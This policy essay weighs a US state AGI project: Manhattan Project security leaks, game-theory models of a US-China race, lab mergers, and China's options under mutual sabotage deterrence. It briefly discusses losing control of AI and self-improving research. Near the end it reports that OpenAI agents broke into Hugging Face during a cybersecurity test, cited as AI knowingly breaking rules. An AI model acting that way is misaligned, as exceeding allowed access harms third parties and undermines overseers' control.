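A government could exempt people case by case, as the Manhattan Project did for refugee physicists. But a rule based on nationality can also affect people it doesn't target, as when the June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

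### Governments leak too

The Manhattan Project had soldiers, fences and censored mail, but Soviet spies still got in. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, and Theodore Hall, an American who joined the project at 18, separately gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design and came sooner than the CIA expected. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

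Citizenship would have been a poor test of loyalty. Hall and David Greenglass, a machinist, both came from New York and both spied for Moscow. Hans Bethe, a refugee from Germany who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, remained loyal. The project also faced the trade-off between secrecy and speed. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each scientist to know only what the job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos, got scientists there more freedom to discuss one another's work, which helped them solve problems but also helped the spies.

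More recent failures involved files, as a theft of model weights would. In a breach disclosed in 2015, hackers whom American officials linked to China took background-check records on 21.5 million people from the government's personnel office. Many of these records listed debts, relatives and foreign contacts, which a foreign intelligence service would want to know about before approaching someone. Giving AI researchers the same clearance checks would create similar records about them. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency. Aschenbrenner wants that agency's experts to test the labs' defences. North Korean hackers used one of the tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

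Supporters of a government project can reply that the state only has to leak less than the labs do. It has kept some secrets for years. The Air Force did not acknowledge the F-117 stealth aircraft until 1988, seven years after its first flight, and an AGI project might need to protect its lead for only a year or two. Personnel records also never had the protection that the government gives its most sensitive weapons programmes.

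Spies leaked secrets from the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, but the United States kept its nuclear monopoly for four years, largely because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights can run them on chips that already exist. An equally serious leak could therefore erase an AI lead completely, so matching the Manhattan Project's security would not be enough.

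### Standards or state control?

Merging the labs would reduce the number of targets. To use invented numbers, suppose each of four labs independently has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 34%. A single project with the same 10% risk would be much safer, provided that attackers did not concentrate on it. But if binding standards cut each lab's risk to 3%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to about 11%, almost as low as for the single project. Merging the labs therefore has a large security advantage only if the government cannot improve their defences while they remain separate.

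Security standards for private companies can also fail. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal data on American military aircraft from Boeing and other contractors, even though these companies work under the Pentagon's security rules. The rules for AI labs would have to be stricter, with regular test attacks and inspectors who could stop work at a lab that failed.

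On balance, the security case favours state-enforced standards over state control. The labs are vulnerable mainly because they lack some of the government's powers and information, and because any lab that slows down alone falls behind. The government can share intelligence and vet staff without directing research, and a common rule would mean that no lab had to slow down alone. State control would not make it harder for staff to remember research secrets or repeat them. Stopping distillation depends on who may use a model, which the government can regulate whoever owns it.

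The case for state control would be stronger if AGI were very close and the labs could not reach SL5 while also serving millions of customers. Even then, the government could start by requiring the highest level of protection only for the most capable unreleased models and let companies run their commercial products under lighter rules.

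## When is it rational for two countries to race?

Better security could protect the American lead, but the government would still have to decide how fast to go. Going faster usually means giving up some safety, and how much is worth giving up depends partly on what China does. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show which beliefs make racing sensible, but not whether those beliefs are true.

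### The same race at two levels of danger

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. A country that holds back keeps developing AI but takes time to test it. Winning safely is worth 1 to either country, and losing to a rival whose AGI is safe is worth 0.2. Disaster, such as losing control of the AI, is worth 0 to both, whoever caused it. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

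If both countries hold back, the risk of disaster is 5% and each has an even chance of winning. Each then expects 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 0.57. If only one races, the risk rises to 20%, but the racer wins 90% of the time when there is no disaster. The racer expects 0.74 and the other country 0.22. If both race, the odds are even again but the risk is 40%, so each expects 0.36. In this low-risk game the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

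| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.22, 0.74 |
| US races | 0.74, 0.22 | 0.36, 0.36 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does: it expects 0.74 rather than 0.57 if China holds back, and 0.36 rather than 0.22 if China races. China can reason the same way. Both therefore race and expect 0.36, although both would prefer the 0.57 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a mutual promise to hold back would not be enough, because each country would gain by breaking it.

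Now suppose racing is more dangerous, with a 50% risk of disaster if one country races and 60% if both do. This is the high-risk game:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.14, 0.46 |
| US races | 0.46, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.24 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, with 0.57 instead of 0.46. But if China races, the United States still does better by racing, with 0.24 instead of 0.14. There are now two stable outcomes, in which neither country would gain by changing course alone. Either both hold back or both race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Each country wants to keep its promise as long as it expects the other to do the same.

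With these numbers, the United States should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that China will too. A government with less confidence would race, even though it would much prefer that neither country did.

### Which beliefs change the answer

Starting from the low-risk game, a large enough change in any one of four beliefs makes racing alone a bad choice.

| Belief | Low-risk game | Racing alone stops paying |
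|---|---|---|
| Risk of disaster if one country races | 20% | Above 38% |
| Lone racer's chance of winning if there is no disaster | 90% | Below 64% |
| Value of losing | 0.2 | Above 0.62 |
| Value of disaster | 0 | Below −1.1 |

How bad a disaster would be matters as much as its probability, though arguments about racing often focus on the probability. In the low-risk game, disaster is only slightly worse than losing. Someone who thinks human extinction would be far worse than a Chinese victory should assign disaster a payoff well below zero.

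According to the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, racing alone is rational only while the risk of disaster is below W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster, both compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates the race could already be a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

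*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. A 10% risk is far below the 38% in the table, but it is more than enough to make racing irrational for someone who thinks disaster would be many times worse than defeat.

Fear of disaster sometimes produces a game of chicken instead of a game of trust. Suppose the value of disaster in the low-risk game is −1. If China races, the United States now expects 0.02 from holding back and −0.04 from racing too, because a second racer would double the risk from 20% to 40%. But if the United States holds back, China still gains slightly by racing. The stable outcomes are now those in which one country races and the other holds back, so a country benefits if it can convince the other that it won't stop.

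Roussel and colleagues find something similar when one country is ahead. In their model, a winner that raced causes disaster 15% of the time, and a winner that paused never does. Suppose that losing is worth nothing, the countries are evenly matched, and both are fairly sure how the technology will develop. By the model's formulas, both race when the harm from a disaster is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and about 9 times, they face a trust dilemma. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does.

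When the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries behave alike, and a disaster would be 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader is likely to win anyway and doesn't want to risk disaster, while the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by cutting corners on safety. If the United States is ahead, it would therefore be rational for it to pause and for China to take advantage of the pause.

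### Would merging the American labs make the race safer?

So far this section has treated each country as a single player, but American labs also compete with one another. A national project that merged them would leave fewer players. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that helps judge whether this would be safer.

In their model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures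 enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. Each team then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e / μ. But it also adds a risk of ε to the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Teams keep cutting corners until the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

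s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity reduces safety, while a higher μ increases it because skill then matters more than taking risks.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x / (e × n − e + 1), where e is enmity, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to that gap divided by e, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e. If the leader were any more cautious, it would be worthwhile for the second team to cut corners and overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's AI has only a 30% chance of being safe.

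Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The risk is lowest when nobody knows how capable any team is, because teams that know they are behind, or that a rival is close, have more reason to gamble. The contest between American and Chinese labs is probably closest to the case where every team knows how capable all the teams are, at least for released models.

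The table gives the risk of disaster for a few cases, all with μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |

If four American labs and one Chinese lab are as hostile as possible to one another, and each knows every lab's capabilities, merging the American labs lowers the risk from 83% to 67%. This is the usual argument for a merger, and Armstrong and colleagues think encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams.

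But American labs probably fear one another less than they fear China. Suppose an American lab has an enmity of 0.2 towards each of its three domestic rivals and 1 towards the Chinese lab, an average of 0.4. Merging the American labs would leave only the fierce rivalry with China, and with full information the risk would rise from 60% to 67%. This comparison is rough, because the model gives every team the same enmity towards all the others, and the Chinese lab would have four fierce rivals before the merger. Still, it shows that the risk depends on how hostile the teams are to each other as well as how many there are.

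A merger could still help by widening the gap between the leader and the next team. The model omits this effect because it treats a merged team as no more capable than any other. But a merged project could pool chips and researchers, and a bigger lead would let it take more care. If the gap grew from 0.2 to 0.5 at an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level would rise from 20% to 50%. So merging the American labs lowers the risk if it lengthens their lead without making the contest with China much more hostile. If Washington announced the project as a race to beat China, it might make the contest much more hostile. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend joint projects to reduce enmity, but that works only if the rivals themselves join, and an all-American merger leaves China out.

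### The case that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions behind the case for racing. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Without the military advantage there would be nothing worth racing for, and a China that did not understand the stakes would not be racing. Katzke and Futerman then argue that the same assumptions make a race dangerous in three ways.

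- It could start a war. If an American system might soon disarm China's nuclear forces, Beijing has a reason to attack or sabotage the project before it is finished. China would hold off if it did not understand the danger, but then the United States would have no need to race. It would hold off if the project were secret, which is hard at this scale. Or it might expect to win, in which case the race is so close that the United States has no spare time for safety.
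- The winner could lose control of its AI. If progress were gradual, other countries would have time to catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement. That leaves little time to learn how to control the system. And an AI that could defeat any army would threaten its owner too if it escaped control.
- Success could destroy American democracy. The few people in charge of such a system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as over China.

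The argument's best point is about speed. It is hard to believe that superintelligence will develop too fast for China to respond but slowly enough for Americans to learn to control it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but anyone who replies that control will be easy is making a further assumption and needs evidence for it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine (11%) chance that its rival will do the same, so an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect. The high-risk game above is also a trust dilemma, but it requires a 48% chance. Whether imperfect checks are enough therefore depends heavily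 on how much better mutual restraint is than the other outcomes.

They also give an example in which a rational government would build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the US government also regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, it will go ahead. Their argument shows that mutual restraint would be better than a race, but not that one country should hold back alone.

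*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and changes the payoffs step by step.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that winning is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
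| Count the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, not their exact sizes. Counting the dangers makes the outcome worse, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Only the last step turns the game into a clear trust dilemma, and it relies on benefits from cooperation that the two countries would still have to achieve. The second step, however, arguably makes racing look better than it is, because it lowers the payoff only when both countries race, although a lone racer takes risks too. In the high-risk game, that danger is enough to make racing alone a mistake.

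Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for taking the dangers seriously partly because racing shortens the time available to manage them. If racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that better models also help with safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical work, but point out that legislatures and treaty negotiators cannot speed up in the same way. A race also makes testing less useful, because a developer that feels unable to stop gains little from learning that its next model is dangerous.

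Some analysts doubt the argument that a country must race because its rival certainly will. In 2025 they thought no race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little and researchers still moved between countries. There is still no public sign of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, and an American one might prompt China to start its own.

### A rival that isn't afraid

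Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. A rival that is certain to race is the hardest case for opponents of racing, and it can arise even when one side is very afraid of disaster.

Suppose American leaders believe the numbers in the high-risk game and Chinese leaders believe those in the low-risk game. China races, because it thinks racing is better whatever the United States does. American leaders foresee this and race too, because racing gives them 0.24 and holding back gives them 0.14. By their own estimate, they end up with less than half of what mutual restraint would have given them. This can happen even if China is neither reckless nor hostile, as long as it thinks AGI is fairly safe.

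Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race has started, the size of a shared danger doesn't affect whether it is rational to continue. If a Chinese AGI would endanger Americans as much as an American one, the United States faces the same disaster whether or not it races, so its decision depends only on the difference between winning and losing. Tan calls this a "suicide region", in which rational countries deploy AI even though they expect the outcome to be worse than nothing. Smaller accidents would not stop them, because the winner would still take everything.

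If joining the race added no risk of disaster, American leaders should join however terrible the disaster would be. But in the high-risk game, American participation raises the risk from 50% to 60%. If American leaders value disaster at −2, their expected payoff is −0.96 if they join and −0.86 if they stay out, so they should stay out even though China is racing. The decision therefore depends largely on how much more dangerous two racing countries are than one. The added danger is probably large if each country cuts corners to stay ahead of the other, but smaller if the first is already going as fast as it can.

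As remedies, Tan proposes that developers pay for the risks they create and that the winner share its gains. Sharing would raise the value of losing, and in the low-risk game, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once losing is worth more than 0.62. But a winner with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share. Liability might restrain companies, but it would be hard to impose on a superpower.

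Aschenbrenner thinks any agreement would be fragile for a similar reason. As quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argues that governments that take AGI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a few months' lead could be permanent, so "breakout" from an agreement would be too tempting. This is right if governments fear losing the race more than an AI disaster, but if they fear disaster more, taking AGI seriously makes breaking an agreement less attractive.

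It is also unclear which country is less afraid. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese officials who read that, and who have read the warning in their own party's journal that AI could threaten human survival, might decide that the United States is the unafraid rival. AI is also harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so both countries might believe they were winning.

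A frightened country therefore has good reason to share evidence of danger with its rival. If both come to fear disaster enough, they are in a trust dilemma, and reliable ways of checking on each other may be enough to prevent a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, checks alone won't work, so an agreement must also penalize cheating.

### What if there is no finish line?

A race needs a point at which the leader gains an advantage the follower can never undo. If AI gives its owners an advantage that grows but never becomes decisive, the case for racing changes.

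Suppose losing is worth 0.8 instead of 0.2, because the follower reaches the same level a little later and remains secure, and the risks are the same as in the low-risk game. If its rival holds back, a country expects 0.86 from holding back too and 0.78 from racing. If its rival races, it expects 0.66 from holding back and 0.54 from racing. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does, so neither country needs to trust the other.

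The country that leads in AI might not gain a decisive advantage over the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that this might require a lead of many levels of capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, and theft and imitation make a wide gap hard to keep. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear powers could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. However, an AI that rapidly improved itself might open a wide gap before anyone could copy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that this is also when its owner would be most likely to lose control of it.

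A government can find racing worthwhile without being sure that the first AGI will be decisive. Suppose losing is worth 0.2 if the first AGI is decisive and 0.8 if it isn't. With the other numbers in the low-risk game unchanged, racing alone is worthwhile if the chance of a decisive AGI is above 30%. Above 46%, racing is better whatever the rival does. Doubts about whether the first AGI will be decisive therefore have to be fairly strong to change the decision, unless the government also thinks racing is very dangerous.

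Competition would not end without a finish line. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a contest with many rounds. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and until it does, both countries earn something from the AI they already have. Each can develop at a normal pace or accelerate. If both choose the normal pace, neither gains by committing to accelerate instead, provided that:

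extra return from the normal pace > (temptation − cost) × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round. The cost is the expected harm from disasters that acceleration might cause. The temptation is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If acceleration raises its chance of winning from 50% to 90%, and winning is worth 0.8 more than losing, the temptation is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32.

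Suppose the cost is 0.1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, a country needs to gain only about 0.02 more per round from the normal pace than from acceleration for restraint to last. If the chance is 50%, it needs to gain 0.22 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to keep up as AGI seems to get closer, when it would matter most.

If winning is not decisive and is worth only 0.2 more than losing, the temptation to accelerate falls to 0.08. This is less than the cost, so the prospect of AGI no longer gives either country a reason to accelerate. But with a 10% chance of AGI arriving, accelerating is still worthwhile if it yields as little as 0.003 more per round from ordinary sales and military uses. Commercial labs depend on those returns, so they could keep racing long after governments had stopped believing in a decisive victory.

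Risks would also accumulate. A 5% chance of disaster each year adds up to about 40% over ten years. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that such cumulative risks could create the conditions for countries to cooperate. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI, when nobody knows how much a lead is worth.

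One response to this uncertainty is to prepare for any outcome. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This strategy makes most sense if the United States could survive coming second. It also weakens the argument for taking over the labs to gain speed, because reaching AGI a few months earlier would not be worth the disruption. Someone who expects the first AGI to be decisive will find the strategy much too passive.

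## How might China respond to an American state project?

China's response to an American AGI project would depend on what its leaders thought the project was for. Even if Washington started one only to avoid falling behind, it might frighten Beijing, because a defensive project and a bid for dominance would need the same chips and researchers. This is a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who gave the best-known account of it in 1978, thought it was worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

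Defensive and offensive uses of AI are very hard to tell apart. A model that finds holes in software can help to repair them or to break in. In a collection of papers that Perry World House and RAND published in September 2025, the political scientist Sarah Kreps adds that outsiders struggle to judge a rival's progress because much of it is in private code and data.

### What a government project would reveal

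American companies would pursue AGI whether or not their government wanted to dominate China, because they expect to make money from it. Beijing therefore learns little about Washington's intentions by watching those companies. A government project would be more informative. As an invented example, suppose Beijing sees a 20% chance that Washington wants dominance. It also thinks Washington would be 60% likely to start a project if it wanted dominance and 20% likely if it wanted only security. When Washington announces a project, Beijing should raise its estimate from 20% to 43%. With other numbers, the estimate would still rise as long as a government that wants dominance is more likely to start a project than one that wants only security.

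China's response would also depend on the project's stated purpose. The congressional commission's phrase "racing to and acquiring" AGI sounds much more threatening than a plan to speed up permits for power stations. A government project would also give a state with an army direct control of the finished system, whereas the Pentagon now has to negotiate with suppliers that may object to how it uses their models.

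But Beijing might see little difference between a state project and the present arrangement. American officials treat China's private labs as tools of the state because Beijing can compel them to help. Chinese officials could reason the same way about American labs, especially after Washington's June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off two models. Aschenbrenner has publicly predicted that the US government will take charge of superintelligence. If Beijing already believes him, the announcement of a state project would add little to its fears.

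Foreign governments might fear most that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten their countries' survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling". This fear could grow as AI improves, even if nobody knows whether such an advantage is technically possible.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that China would not wait to see how an American state project turned out. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They picture an American Manhattan Project as a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily spot it, and it would be vulnerable to attack. If the project succeeded, China would be at America's mercy, and if the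 researchers lost control of their AI, everyone might die. Hendrycks and colleagues think Beijing would accept neither risk, and that the typical result would be "extreme escalation".

*Superintelligence Strategy* attributes this plan to the commission, but the compound is closer to Aschenbrenner's secure site than to the contracts the commission proposed. Data centres scattered around the country would be a less obvious target, but China would have the same motive to attack them. That motive would apply equally to a private project that might give the United States a monopoly on superintelligence.

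Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which each superpower expects its rivals to sabotage any bid it makes for AI dominance. They think this standoff already exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and disrupt. Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps.

| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and spy on their devices and buildings |
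| Covert sabotage | Steal model weights, spoil training runs or make chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Delete code or launch cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

Covert sabotage could be hard to recognise, because training runs often go wrong anyway. Physical attacks would be obvious, but Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a country could protect itself by putting its data centres underground. Building underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the data centres would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

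The standoff can stay stable only if each side knows that the other is willing to attack and what would provoke it, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to put data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small rogue states, and allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary chatbot services. They also want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

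This last condition conflicts with protecting American labs from theft, because the same defences would make a project harder to monitor and sabotage. Beijing could see SL5, the highest level of lab security, as preparation for a bid for dominance.

### Could China see the danger in time?

The clearest red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

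A private lab could cross this line as easily as a government. Hendrycks and Khoja say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most frontier AI companies plan to cross it. Leaving development to companies would therefore not remove China's reason for sabotage.

There may be no clear moment when a lab crosses the line. METR found that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, although people still direct the work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a country can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. David Abecassis adds in *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, so predicting it would be harder still for a foreign government.

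Spies can look for chips and data centres, but new algorithms are much harder to see. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. He worries that one country might miss a breakthrough, or mistake a rival's large stock of chips for a bid for superintelligence when it was only meant to expand cloud computing.

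False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that the United States starts recursive AI self-improvement. Suppose also that Chinese intelligence would detect it 90% of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without it. An alarm would then have only about a 16% chance of being real. A single government project would be easier to find than a dozen competing labs, but secrecy would make its progress harder to judge.

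Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI's Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a country needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. He would rather limit chip production or the computing power a country concentrates in data centres. These limits would be easier to monitor, but they would prevent advanced AI development altogether and delay some of its benefits.

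Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between the start of recursive self-improvement and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. Nobody knows exactly how damaging a cyberattack on America's critical infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, but rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold.

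That example also counts against them. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review said the United States might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If uncertainty about the American response protects the power grid, it could protect American data centres too.

### How much would sabotage achieve?

Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay an AI project but not stop it, because developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he describes, sabotage slowed both countries, but he has yet to see it halt AI development.

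China might be satisfied with delaying the American labs, since a six-month setback could erase most or all of their lead. But the United States could then do the same to China.

There is also a problem with the threat itself. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so the fear of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. More precisely, a country gains by continuing when:

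chance of surviving sabotage × value of success > extra cost of trying

If success is worth 50 times what the project costs, the project is worth attempting even with a 3% chance of surviving sabotage. To deter the United States, China would therefore have to make sabotage almost certain to work or threaten to retaliate against something other than the project. Abecassis warns that threatening wider retaliation brings a much greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

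Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could help even if it didn't stop a determined rival. A country that fortified its data centres would have less money for research, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. The threat might also push it towards safer methods. These benefits are real, but much weaker than an assurance that every bid for dominance will fail.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as the ability to see an attack coming and know who launched it. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison is unfair, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM means disrupting a project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb. But an American AI project, unlike Iran's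 nuclear program, would belong to a country that already has nuclear weapons. States might also have to carry out MAIM's threats repeatedly, whereas nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks, and any attack under MAIM could lead to war.

The history of China's own bomb makes it hard to be confident that China would attack American data centres. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, and even sounded out the Soviet government about it. They decided against an attack, though China had no nuclear weapons until it tested its first bomb in October 1964. China would be attacking a country that already has them.

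Rendall and colleagues share these doubts. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to start a war over what looks like harmless research. But they think leaders might take the risk if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Tension over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, would add to the danger.

China could respond in less dangerous ways than a missile strike, such as starting its own crash programme, spying more aggressively or building more nuclear weapons. An American project would probably provoke some of these long before China considered a strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence through sabotage is likely to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let smaller projects do the same work.

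### Would AGI undermine nuclear deterrence?

China's main reason to attack would disappear if its nuclear weapons could protect it even from a country with AGI. James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that they probably could. China could disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, move or disguise its weapons, and choose between plans at random so that no computer could predict its next move. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into an American city. And a full first strike would require many things to go right at once, yet the United States could not rehearse it.

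Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy but is very hard to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He compares war between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. If he is right, China could tolerate an American lead in AI, and the United States would gain less from a crash programme.

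But leaders might not believe him. Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do, even if they are wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country losing ground might let computers decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, and that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Either response could make China more dangerous, even if it never attacked a data centre.

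In the Perry World House collection, Kreps and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagree about whether developing AGI faster would be safer. Kreps thinks the danger is greatest in the period before AGI, when countries can easily misjudge each other's progress. She would shorten that period by developing AGI quickly and openly, and hopes AGI could then help leaders foresee how a rival would react in a crisis. Brundage thinks speed is the danger. He says competition has already cut outside safety testing to days or weeks, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for months. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people understand what is happening.

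Kreps and Brundage also disagreed about timing. In 2025 Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast. Their advice conflicts, but both give reasons to avoid a secret crash programme, which would move fast and leave China unsure what the United States was doing.

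### Could a government control a crisis better than companies?

Kreps gives one of the better arguments for state control. Companies follow their own timetables and interests, so they can weaken the signals governments send each other, and a corporate mistake could start a crisis no government wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules. If the agents had broken into a Chinese lab instead, Beijing could have mistaken a company's accident for an attack by the US government.

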